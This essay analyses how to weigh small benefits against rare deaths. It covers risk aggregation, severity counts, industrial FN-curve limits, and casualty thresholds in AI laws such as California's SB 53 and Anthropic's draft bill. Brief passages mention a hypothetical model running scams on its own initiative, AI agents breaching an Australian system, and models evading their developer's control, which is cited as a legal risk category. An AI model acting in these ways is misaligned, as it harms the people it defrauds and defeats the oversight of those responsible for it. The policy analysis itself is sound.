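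Dougherty sets institutional roles aside, but the distinction between one act and many is harder for an institution to use. A driver makes one trip at a time and can expect never to kill anyone. A company makes one decision that creates 10 million small gambles, and it can predict the 20 deaths. If it judged each user separately, it would approve every gamble. Its verdict could also depend on how many users it considered at once. Suppose it discounts the claim of whoever might die by the chance of a death, and counts competing claims only if they are at least a tenth as strong as that discounted claim. It could then offer the service to 12 users at a time but not to 13, and still reach all 10 million in small batches.

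The ex ante view has no such problem if the risks fall evenly. If the company releases 1,000 services like the restricted one to the same 6 million users, each user gains five weeks of health and faces a 1-in-3,000 risk of death, an expected loss of about five days, so everyone's prospects still improve. But if the same vulnerable people bear the risk each time, their total risk may become serious even though each release looks acceptable. An institution that releases many systems would therefore have to track each group's total risk across all of them.

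### People in the far future

Some philosophers think we should do much more to protect people who will live thousands of years from now, because there may be so many of them. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that limited aggregation gives these people only weak claims, even if they have the same moral standing as people alive today. In her example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients from near-certain death or pay for research on AI security. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill all 100 million people in a country, preventing 50 deaths on average.

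Ex ante, each of the 100 million people gains only a tiny reduction in risk. Curran compares them to Harry, who sees a child choking across a dangerous road and must help, although crossing exposes him to a very small risk of death. She infers that such risks do not count against someone else's near-certain death. Ex post, the case for the research is weaker than if it prevented about 50 separate deaths, because a catastrophe would kill everybody or nobody. The research will almost certainly make no difference, so each claim shrinks by more than 99.9999%. People in the far future are in a similar position because we can rarely affect their lives with much confidence, though Curran allows for exceptions, such as leaving them money in trust.

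One reply is to decide which claims count before discounting them. The claims against dying in the catastrophe would then be judged at full strength, and their total after discounting would outweigh the patients' claims. Curran objects that this would forbid a new flight path that saves many passengers time but creates a minute risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. Francis's distinction avoids this objection because the islander's tiny risk is too weak to stop the passengers' convenience from counting, while a tiny risk of death can still count against certain death. Lazar's final version also seems to favour the research, since 50 expected deaths outweigh ten.

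Curran and Francis mainly disagree about whether counting such small risks against the deaths of the ten patients would disrespect those patients. Curran thinks it would, while Francis sees no disrespect to the Texans in protecting millions of people from a small chance of death. I find Francis more convincing, because Harry's case involves only one person on each side, and denying that small risks count would also mean saving Ted rather than 800 New Yorkers. Curran does not insist that we give up protecting people from catastrophe. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can permit such protection and also forbid sacrificing a life to save many people from inconvenience.

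Linked risks affect the release decision too. Suppose the full release will probably kill nobody, but has a 1-in-500,000 chance of killing all 10 million users through a single fault. Each user still has a 2-in-a-million risk, and the average number of deaths is 20, so the ex ante view treats this release like the original one. The ex post view, as Curran applies it, forbids the release that is sure to kill 20 people but permits this one, because each claim is now small enough for the lost minutes to count. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same average number of separate deaths needs a further rule, such as a limit on how often accidents may kill many people.

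### What the company knows about its users

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that we should not use one model of risk for every case, and that the ex ante model suits cases where people's claims do not conflict. The release decision is such a case if every user gains and nobody can tell who will die. An ex post rule would be easier to apply in one respect, because the company would only need to estimate how many people will die. But most products with millions of users cause some deaths, so the rule would forbid most of those with small benefits.

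The ex ante rule requires the company to know more about how the risk is distributed. The risk from such a service probably varies a great deal with a user's condition, as ChatGPT Health's errors with the asthma case suggest.

Suppose that all the deaths in the release decision fall on 100,000 users with one medical condition. Under the full release, each of them has a 1-in-5,000 risk of death, an expected loss of nearly three days. If a claim counts only when it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, the other users' gain of 53 minutes each does not count, and the full release fails. Under the restricted release, each at-risk user's expected loss is about seven hours, so the 53 minutes count and the release passes. The company could do better by choosing the full release but keeping these 100,000 people off the service. They would lose 10 healthy life-years in total,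 but all 20 deaths would be prevented.

The ex ante verdict can also depend on how we describe the people at risk. In Francis's example, a virus will kill Superman, who is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. The victim is certain to die if we describe him as Superman, but Clark Kent and Bruce Wayne each have a 50% chance of dying. Francis proposes that we describe people in a way that matches their own view of their risk, but only for cases in which everyone has the same information. A health company and its users may have different information, because the company has records of errors that users can't see, and users know things about their health that the company may not.

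The company can reduce this gap by telling users which conditions make the service dangerous and asking whether they have them. If it could easily find out who is at risk and chooses not to, it should not be able to defend the deaths as bad luck. Once it has checked, the most realistic option is an ex ante rule that uses the risk to each group it can distinguish instead of the average. Under the full release, this rule would still permit up to 24 deaths that nobody could have predicted, and more if the service had more users, so a company that wants to limit total deaths needs a separate limit.

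## Counting the gravely harmed: rules that combine severity and scope

The simplest limit on total deaths is a count, and a count can cover other grave harms too. Let L be a severity line, here a level of welfare that means the same for everyone, and let C(x) be the number of people who fall below it under option x. The rule forbids x whenever

C(x) > n

where n is a number that somebody fixes in advance. Suppose again that everyone in the release decision would otherwise have 80 healthy years over a lifetime, so that users who die have had only 40. If the line is at 60 healthy years, C is 20 for the full release, two for the restricted release and zero for holding back. A limit of ten forbids only the full release.

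### One shared point of comparison

This rule needs very little information about welfare. In the earlier example, Clara and Dan have 2 and 5 under option x and 4 each under option y. If the line is at 3, Clara is below it under x and nobody is below it under y. Tripling Dan's distance from the line turns his 5 into 9 and his 4 into 6. The sum was higher under y, by 8 to 7, and is now higher under x, by 11 to 10, but the count is still one under x and zero under y.

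The same holds for any rescaling that leaves the line in place. If f is an increasing function and f(L) = L, then f(W) is below L exactly when W is. We can use a different f for each person without moving anyone across the line. We therefore only need one point on Clara's scale that matches one point on Dan's. We don't need to know whose gains are larger, or which of two people on the same side is better off.

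One shared point on everyone's welfare scale is enough to set a limit but not to rank every option. Among options that leave everyone above the line, we may still rescale each person's welfare separately, so Arrow's argument applies as before, and any rule that ranks these options and satisfies Pareto must let one person always prevail. Ranking options only by the number of people who fall below the line avoids a dictator by violating Pareto. If nobody falls below it, this rule ranks an option that gives everyone an extra healthy year equal to one that gives them nothing. In the release decision, the rule ranks holding back first and the full release last, however much the other users gain.

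If the company uses the count as a limit, the count only has to rule options out, and the company can choose among the rest in some other way. A limit of ten rules out the full release, so the company could compare the restricted release with holding back by the weighted sum, where k is the weight on the small gains. The restricted release has the higher sum if k is above 0.13. The limit also protects against setting k too high. If the company wrongly set k at 2, the sum would favour the full release, but the limit would still forbid it.

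A real company would have to decide whom to count. Some users will fall below 60 healthy years whatever it does, so it should count only the people whom the release pushes below that line. It must also decide whether to subtract the people whom the release saves. In the variant where the restricted release kills two users and saves 15, and the full release kills 20 and saves 25, both releases reduce the number of people below the line, so a limit of ten on the net increase permits both. A limit of ten on the number harmed forbids the full release, even though it would result in five fewer deaths than holding back.

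Many rules define severity by the size of a loss instead of the level where someone ends up. These rules need a different shared point, a loss for Dan that is as bad as some standard loss for Clara, which requires only one unit comparison.

### Sen's objections to counting the poor

In 1976 Sen criticised the most common measure of poverty, the share of people with incomes below a poverty line. He proposed two requirements that it fails. Measured poverty should rise if a poor person loses income and nothing else changes, and it should also rise if a poor person's money goes to someone richer.

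The same objections apply to counting people below a severity line. In the table, the line is at 60 healthy years and everyone except Ann and Ben is above it throughout.

| Healthy years | People below the line | Total shortfall | Shortfall with Sen's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 55, Ben 55 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Ann 51, Ben 59 | 2 | 10 | 12.7 |
| Ann 40, Ben 61 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Moving from the first row to the second takes four years from Ann and gives them to Ben, and the count does not change. In the third row, Ann loses another 11 years while Ben gains two and crosses the line, so the count improves. The total shortfall catches Ann's loss in the third row but not the transfer in the second. Sen's own measure catches both, because it weights each shortfall by the person's rank among those below the line. Where two people are below it, the worse-off person's shortfall counts twice as much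 as the other's. (The last column is scaled so that equal shortfalls add up to the ordinary total.)

These improvements require more comparisons. To add up shortfalls, we have to compare how far people fall below the line, and to use Sen's weights we also have to know who is worse off than whom. Both comparisons are easy for incomes, since a pound of shortfall is a pound for everybody, but for welfare they bring back much of the difficulty that made counting people attractive.

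A company can also lower its count by concentrating harm on people who are already badly off. Suppose that 1,000 users have an illness that limits them to at most 55 healthy years, whatever the company does. If all 20 deaths fall on these users, nobody crosses the line, because they were already below it, and the full release passes any limit. No company is likely to plan this, but one that tracks only crossings has little reason to fix errors that affect very sick users, who probably rely on a health service more than most.

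A second line at 45 healthy years would count these deaths. Each further line requires another shared point of comparison, and with enough lines we could compare everybody's levels. But we would still not know how to weigh the counts against each other. Suppose a rule allows at most ten deaths and at most 1,000 serious injuries. It permits a product that causes nine deaths and 999 serious injuries but forbids one that causes 11 deaths and no injuries. If a serious injury counts as 0.105 of a death, as in the US Department of Transportation's guidance, the permitted product does about ten times as much harm as the forbidden one.

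### Severity in human rights assessments

The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights also combine severity with scope, but they treat scope as one of the things that can make an impact severe. They ask companies to deal first with their most severe effects on people's rights. The UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* says an impact can be severe because of any one of three characteristics: how grave it is (scale), how many people it affects or could affect (scope), and how hard it is to restore those people to their earlier position (irremediability). A single death can therefore be severe. According to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the principles also cover businesses that buy and use AI systems without developing them.

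Kernell and Veiberg's *Phase 3* (2020), written for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, suggests how to score digital products on each characteristic, with A as the most serious grade.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 20% of the local population, or over 50% of an identifiable group | Over 10% of the population, or 10–50% of a group | Over 5% of the population, or under 10% of a group |
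| Scale | Possible death, or health effects that could greatly reduce the quality or length of life | Loss of basic necessities such as education or a livelihood, or harm to priority public services or to things a group values highly | Everything else |
| Irremediability | Difficult or impossible to put right | Possible but not easy | Easy |

One of Kernell and Veiberg's examples is an algorithm that helps judges with sentencing by predicting who will reoffend, where defendants cannot appeal against the prediction. They give it B for scope, because it mainly affects a vulnerable indigenous group, A for scale and B for irremediability. They conclude that the impact might be of high severity, but they give no formula for combining the grades.

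Scope is graded by percentage because absolute numbers can hide discrimination. If a platform harms only 0.1% of its users, but these make up 25% of a religious minority, the second figure matters more. But when the user base is very large, many deaths can look like a small scope. The full release kills 0.0002% of its users and the restricted release 0.00003%. With users as the group, both releases get C for scope and A for scale and irremediability, so the grades do not distinguish 20 deaths from two.

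This matters less for Kernell and Veiberg's purpose, since they want companies to address every harm and use severity only to decide the order. Likelihood is a secondary consideration, for when a company cannot address several severe risks at once. They also deny that there is a universal threshold at which impacts become severe. A company deciding whether to release a system at all would have to set one itself.

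The Guiding Principles do bar a company from offsetting harm to people's rights with benefits to rights elsewhere, so it could not subtract the number of users a service saves from the number it kills. Kernell and Veiberg worry that assessing benefits and harms together encourages companies to do this without admitting it. They give the example of a surveillance company that calls its technology a net benefit because it reduces violent crime, although it also leads to more wrongful arrests of people from ethnic minorities. Their concern is a good reason to report harms separately. It is less clear that it should decide between two versions of a health service when the version that harms more people also saves many more who would otherwise have died.

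### Can we add up scores for different rights?

The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but it does not give them a method. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes a model in which assessors rate each right separately for likelihood and severity, on scales such as low, medium, high and very high. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how much of the relevant group it could affect. Severity depends on how grave the harm is and how much effort it would take to reverse.

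Mantelero accepts that social scientists could combine the ratings for different rights into one index but thinks the law forbids it, because each right needs its own protection. For example, protecting personal data well does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable. Where two rights conflict, a court may decide that one prevails, but that is a separate step after assessors have rated the effect on each.

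Canada's official assessment tool for automated decisions is an example of what Mantelero objects to. It scores six aspects of a system, for a maximum of 126 points. Effects on fundamental rights can add at most 20 points, while data management can add 44. If an agency earns at least 80% of the available points for consultation and other precautions, the tool takes 15% off the total. Mantelero finds no evidence for either percentage. A total of 60 would fall to 51, a reduction equal to almost half the maximum score for effects on rights.

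Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, propose a list of "cumulative and additive" measures of severity, including how long an infringement lasts, how many people it could affect, whether it breaks several laws at once, how serious the affected people and society think it is, and how it affects people's lives. But they rate severity only as low, medium or high, and insist that somebody must judge the case as a whole instead of calculating the answer.

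The two approaches are therefore closer than they seem. We can agree that violating a second right makes things worse without agreeing that protecting one right makes up for violating another. The first claim doesn't require us to weigh rights against each other, because it compares a harm with the same harm plus another. We do have to weigh them when we compare a system that does more damage to privacy with one that discriminates more.

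Adding up ratings would set a rate for weighing one harm against another, but the rate would be arbitrary because assigning different numbers to the steps can change the result, as it can with life-satisfaction scales. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, a system rated high for discrimination and low for privacy ties with one rated medium for both. If high counts as 4, the first system is worse. The problem also affects Mantelero's index for a single right, since assessors must still decide whether a likely but moderate harm is a greater risk than an unlikely but grave one.

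Setting a separate limit for each right would avoid adding up the ratings. Someone would still have to decide which invasion of privacy is as serious as a "high" degree of discrimination, but courts already make some such comparisons. Malgieri and Santos point out that the European Court of Human Rights has called the right to life and the ban on torture the "most fundamental provisions" of the European Convention.

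### Individual and societal risk

Engineers and safety regulators have long set limits on deaths from dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. They must consider probability as well as severity and scope. They usually set one limit for individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying from the hazard in a year, and another for societal risk, which concerns accidents that kill many people.

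A small risk to each person can still add up to many deaths. In an example from the TU Delft textbook chapter *Safety Standards*, a car has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 cars, it can expect one death in 100 years. If it sells 10 million, it can expect 100 deaths every year. Each owner's risk is the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would not distinguish them.

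Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the distinction to Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr described the distinction as a difference in values. On an individual scale, each further day of disability counts as worse than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr thought that democracies use a mixture of individual and societal scales, while autocracies and armies rely too much on the societal one. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies are now setting such limits for everyone else, and that elected institutions should do so instead. Starr's individual scale gives extra weight to long disabilities, but it still adds up harm across people, so enough people disabled for a day would outweigh one person disabled for a year.

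The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets a limit on risk and weighs costs against benefits below it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. In the highest, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. As a guide, this region starts at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the good of society. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. By TU Delft's estimate, lifelong exposure to an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 shortens the average life by 117 days, and exposure to one in a million by about one day.

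Between these limits, people may run a risk for its benefits if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Those responsible must compare the cost of each further precaution with the harm it would prevent. HSE can favour safety in this comparison by excusing them from a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose that the gains and deaths in the release decision all occur within one year. If the risk falls evenly on users, it is 2 in a million under the full release, in the middle region, and 1 in 3 million under the restricted release, which is broadly acceptable. But if all the deaths fall on the 100,000 users with one medical condition, their risk is 1 in 5,000 under the full release, twice the limit for the public, and 1 in 50,000 under the restricted release.

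The ALARP test supports the restrictions even if the risk is spread evenly, because they save 720 healthy life-years and give up 400. We could also treat holding the service back as a precaution, which would save the remaining 80 healthy life-years but give up 600, 7.5 times as many. Whether 7.5 is grossly disproportionate depends on how we weigh small gains against deaths, so we still need an exchange rate between them.

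HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999–2000, farming, forestry and related work killed about one worker in 13,000, and construction about one in 21,000. The limits apply to the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. For new housing near a chemical plant, HSE advises against permission if a resident's risk would exceed ten in a million a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. This limit is stricter partly because refusing new houses costs much less than altering a plant beside existing ones. So even limits that apply regardless of the benefits depend partly on the cost of meeting them.

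HSE usually measures the risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone who always works 40 hours a week near the hazard. Otherwise, an employer could meet the limit by regularly replacing workers so that no one was exposed for long. An AI company could likewise make each user's risk look small by measuring it for only one session or one version of its service.

### How often may an accident kill many people?

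A limit on individual risk doesn't rule out disasters. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues explain in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that everyone near a plant may face a low risk while a single accident could still kill many of them. They add that a large accident can shock a nation, whereas the public may hardly notice many small ones.

Regulators therefore draw a curve of accident frequency against deaths, called an FN-curve. For each number N, it shows F(N), the expected number of accidents a year that kill N or more people. A common type of limit is a line that the curve must not cross:

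F(N) ≤ a ÷ N^α for every N

The constant a sets the height of the line and α sets its slope. If α is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If α is 2, they must be 100 times rarer, which expresses a particular aversion to large disasters. Each point on the line pairs a count like C with a limit on how often it may occur.

HSE specifies one point, proposing that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The Dutch criterion for hazardous plants is a full line, with a = 0.001 and α = 2, or 0.001 ÷ N². Jonkman and colleagues report that the Dutch government developed it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied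 it to other major hazards. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found European practice converging on the same values.

To compare the two criteria, the table extends the British point into a line with a slope of 1, though other extensions are possible.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit per year | British limit per year, extended |
|---|---|---|
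| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 (HSE's own figure) |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than the British one, but the two limits are used differently. The British limit marks where a risk becomes intolerable, and companies should reduce lower risks too. The Dutch limit, as TU Delft describes it, is a reference point for the authorities, who must justify any plant that exceeds it and also explain why the risk from a plant within it is acceptable.

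A single-point criterion has the weakness that Sen found in the poverty headcount, because it ignores how far an accident exceeds 50 deaths. The version of the full release with a 1-in-500,000 chance of killing all 10 million users through one fault would pass, since that chance is a hundredth of what the British criterion allows. HSE would probably not accept this conclusion, because it also says that some consequences are too extreme to risk however unlikely, and it limits direct use of its criterion to major industrial installations.

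The slope of a full line determines how it treats the same fault. The release exceeds the limit on the extended British line by a factor of 2,000, whether the 20 expected deaths a year come from the single fault or happen one by one. It exceeds the Dutch limit by a factor of 20,000 if the deaths happen separately and 200 billion if they come from the single fault. Both versions of the release fail partly because the lines are meant for one plant, whereas the service reaches 10 million people. To use such a line for AI, a regulator would have to decide how the limit should grow with the number of users.

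HSE admits that it has no agreed weights for comparing a child's death with an old person's, or death from a dreaded disease such as cancer with other deaths. An FN-curve needs no such weights because every death counts as one. But anyone who draws the limit must decide how much rarer an accident has to be if it kills ten times as many people, a comparison that a plain count of deaths doesn't require.

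### Are such limits consistent?

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. The judgements can be unreasonable because they depend only on the point where a curve comes closest to the line, or exceeds it most.

Suppose the limit is 1 ÷ N. One plant has a single type of accident, which kills 100 people and happens 0.011 times a year. It fails, because the limit at 100 deaths is 0.01. A second plant has accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, but it passes because its curve, 0.9 ÷ N, is always below the limit. Accidents at the plant that fails kill an average of 1.1 people a year, compared with 6.7 at the plant that passes.

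*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates the inconsistency with two systems under the same limit. The first has 0.1 accidents a year that kill ten people each, and the second has 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 each. Each system is exactly at the limit. If we treat them as one system and double the limit, the combined system should also be exactly at the limit, but it isn't.

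| | Accidents a year killing 10 or more | Accidents a year killing 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second system | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Doubled limit | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Share of the limit used | 55% | 50% |

The pair now seems to have plenty of room for further risk. If we keep the original limit instead, the pair fails, because 0.11 is more than 0.1. Either way, the verdict depends on whether we assess the systems separately or together. A limit on the average number of deaths would not have this problem, as long as we added the limits together when we combined systems. The same is true of a limit on the plain count when we know how many people will die.

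Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, which means giving every accident a number for how bad it is and choosing the option with the lowest average. This method is consistent, but somebody has to choose the numbers. If an accident's badness is the number of deaths, both of Evans and Høj's systems score 1 a year. If it is the square of that number, the first scores 10 and the second 100. A regulator who draws an FN-line has to make a similar choice about its slope, so the method is no more arbitrary than an FN-line in this respect. However, it does not determine how much average harm is tolerable. To decide that, we have to weigh deaths against the benefits of the activity.

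Regulators do not rely on the lines alone, which is one defence of them. HSE says that the technique has drawbacks but has proved helpful "in the absence of much else", and it treats its criteria as guidelines. The plant that kills 6.7 people a year would pass the line but would still have to reduce its risk under the ALARP test. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, even describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction for purely societal risks and instead asking companies to take cheaper precautions voluntarily. Inconsistency does little damage if crossing a line only leads to a closer look, but it matters much more if crossing it means an automatic ban, since a company could then change the outcome by splitting or merging its products.

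Another defence questions whether two systems at their limits must together be exactly at a doubled limit. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed starting from a limit for the whole country, which TU Delft gives as

E(N) + 3σ(N) ≤ 100β

where E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year, σ(N) is their standard deviation, and β is lower for risks that people do not choose. Applied to Evans and Høj's systems, the left-hand side is about 10 for the first and 31 for the second, but only 33 for both together, because independent accidents rarely happen in the same year. Someone who especially wants to avoid years with very many deaths can therefore reasonably judge the pair to be less bad than the sum of its parts.

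The committee's approach also makes the choice of system less arbitrary, because it derives the limit for each site from the national one. With 1,000 independent sites and β = 0.03, the constant for each site is

a = [100β ÷ (3√1,000)]² = 0.001

which is the Dutch criterion for hazardous plants. If there were 4,000 sites, each would get a quarter of that. This answers the complaint that a company could gain by splitting one system into many, but only if a regulator counts all the sites and the accidents really are independent. Copies of one AI model share the same faults, so treating each product that uses the model as a separate site would understate the chance that many fail together.

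All these methods, including Evans and Verlander's, depend on estimates of how often rare accidents happen. Jonkman and colleagues report that estimates for industrial accidents can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the analyst's judgement and model. The Dutch authorities responded by prescribing a single model, which makes verdicts more uniform but leaves less room for information about a particular site. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers risk estimates for the most advanced AI systems too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision. It recommends using limits on risk mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger further precautions.

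## Casualty and damage thresholds in AI laws and company policies

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines catastrophic AI risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Either harm must come from "a single incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

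The first half is a count like C(x) > n from the previous section, with n = 50 and serious injury as the severity threshold. The law's list of definitions doesn't define "serious injury", so someone will have to decide whether two years of severe depression qualifies.

California's law sets a threshold of more than 50 people and requires the risk to be "material", but it does not say how likely the harm must be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also uses a figure of 50 deaths, but pairs it with a frequency of one in 5,000 a year. Under the California law, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 51 people might count, although it amounts to about 0.05 deaths on average, while an accident certain to kill exactly 50 would not.

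The risk must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Bad medical advice is none of these, since careless advice isn't murder or assault. The definition would therefore probably leave out even the version of the full release with a 1-in-500,000 chance of killing all 10 million users through one fault, although that many deaths would be far above the limit of 50 people.

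### People or property

Deaths and serious injuries count equally toward the limit, so an incident that crushes the hands of 51 people would exceed it, but one that kills 50 people would not.

The law joins its limits for harm to people and damage to property with "or", so the two are never added together. The table shows the value of four incidents using the US Department of Transportation's figures of $14.2 million for a death and about $1.5 million for a serious injury.

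| Incident | Over 50 people? | Over $1 billion? | Over either limit? | Harm at the department's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 serious injuries, no damage | Yes | No | Yes | $76 million |
| $1.01 billion of damage, nobody hurt | No | Yes | Yes | $1.01 billion |
| 40 deaths and $900 million of damage | No | No | No | $1.47 billion |
| 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage | No | No | No | $1.71 billion |

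Lawmakers could have closed this gap by adding the two kinds of harm:

people ÷ 50 + damage ÷ $1 billion > 1

The incident with 40 deaths would then score 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and exceed the limit. But this formula treats $20 million of damage as equal to one person killed or seriously injured. Because the law uses "or" instead, people who would never agree on a price for a death can still agree on whether an incident is over the limit. However, the law misses incidents that would score as high as 2 under the formula.

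The bill's history suggests that nobody derived the two limits from a common value. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version in which the limits were more than 100 people and more than $1 billion. By the committee's later analysis, the number of people had fallen to 50 but the dollar limit had not changed, so the implied value of a person had doubled from $10 million to $20 million.

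### One incident at a time

In the invented decision, the full release leads to 20 deaths, but they occur in separate conversations, probably on different days. They would most naturally count as 20 incidents with one death each. If the company ran 100 such services, 2,000 people would die, but no single incident would come near the limit, and adding more services or users would not change this.

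A lawyer could argue that releasing a faulty model is the single incident. The law doesn't define "incident" on its own, so a court might accept this, but the word "single" would then exclude very little. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used broader wording that covered damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure whether it came from one incident or several related ones.

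The restriction also affects conduct on the law's list. Suppose a model runs scams on its own initiative and takes $100 from each of 20 million people. That is theft by false pretence, which SB 53 names, and the victims lose $2 billion in total. But if each scam counts as a separate incident, each incident causes a loss of only $100.

There are good reasons to have a special law about single large disasters. Such a disaster, like one at a chemical plant, can shock a country more than the same number of separate deaths. Scattered harms are also hard to attribute to a model, as the lawsuit over the woman with epilepsy illustrates, and courts and consumer regulators already deal with them. But scattered deaths are no less bad for the people who die, and they are the kind to expect from a product like a health service.

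### What a limit triggers

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they will do about it. They must follow that framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not block the release of a model that passes the state's limit, so a company has to hold a model back only if its own framework requires it.

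Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, but also a loss of control over a model that injures one person. The law uses a threshold of 50 victims to define a broad class of risks in advance, but a much lower one for some specific, alarming events that have already happened.

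New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, but the final act leaves out the outside audits in earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, also largely copies the definition (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). California's two thresholds began as a compromise in its legislature and are becoming an American standard.

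The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale effect on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, without specifying a number of casualties. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the code, they set their own risk tiers, including any casualty thresholds, and decide whether a model's risk is acceptable before they go ahead with it.

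For incidents that have already happened, the Act's limit is far stricter than California's, because a single death can make an incident serious. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. A low limit achieves little if companies can't tell, or can dispute, which events it covers. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, which involved its agents, and has not said whether it reported the agents' breach of an Australian system.

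### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, the news site Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill that would let the government block the release of a model based on California's thresholds. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Department of Commerce would ask a federal judge in Washington to order the block. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

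| Rule | Limit | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Published plans, risk assessments and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No number for systemic risk; one death for a serious incident | The company's own decision on whether the risk is acceptable; incident reports |
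| Anthropic's draft bill | California's numbers, but the risk must be imminent | A court order to halt the model |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the bill, the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or about AI-powered fraud of any size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) finds that none of the incidents leading AI companies have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so none would meet the bill's threshold.

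Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the numbers come directly from California law. He added that they would not free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. He conceded that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

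The appeal to California law is weak because California's numbers apply to plans and reports. A threshold that is reasonable for deciding who must write a safety plan could be much too high or too low for deciding when a judge may halt a model.

Cimino is only partly right about other powers. Victims could still sue, and Cimino says that national-security powers and export controls would remain. But according to CNA, the draft forbids any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and it is unclear whether the draft would let the government do so again.

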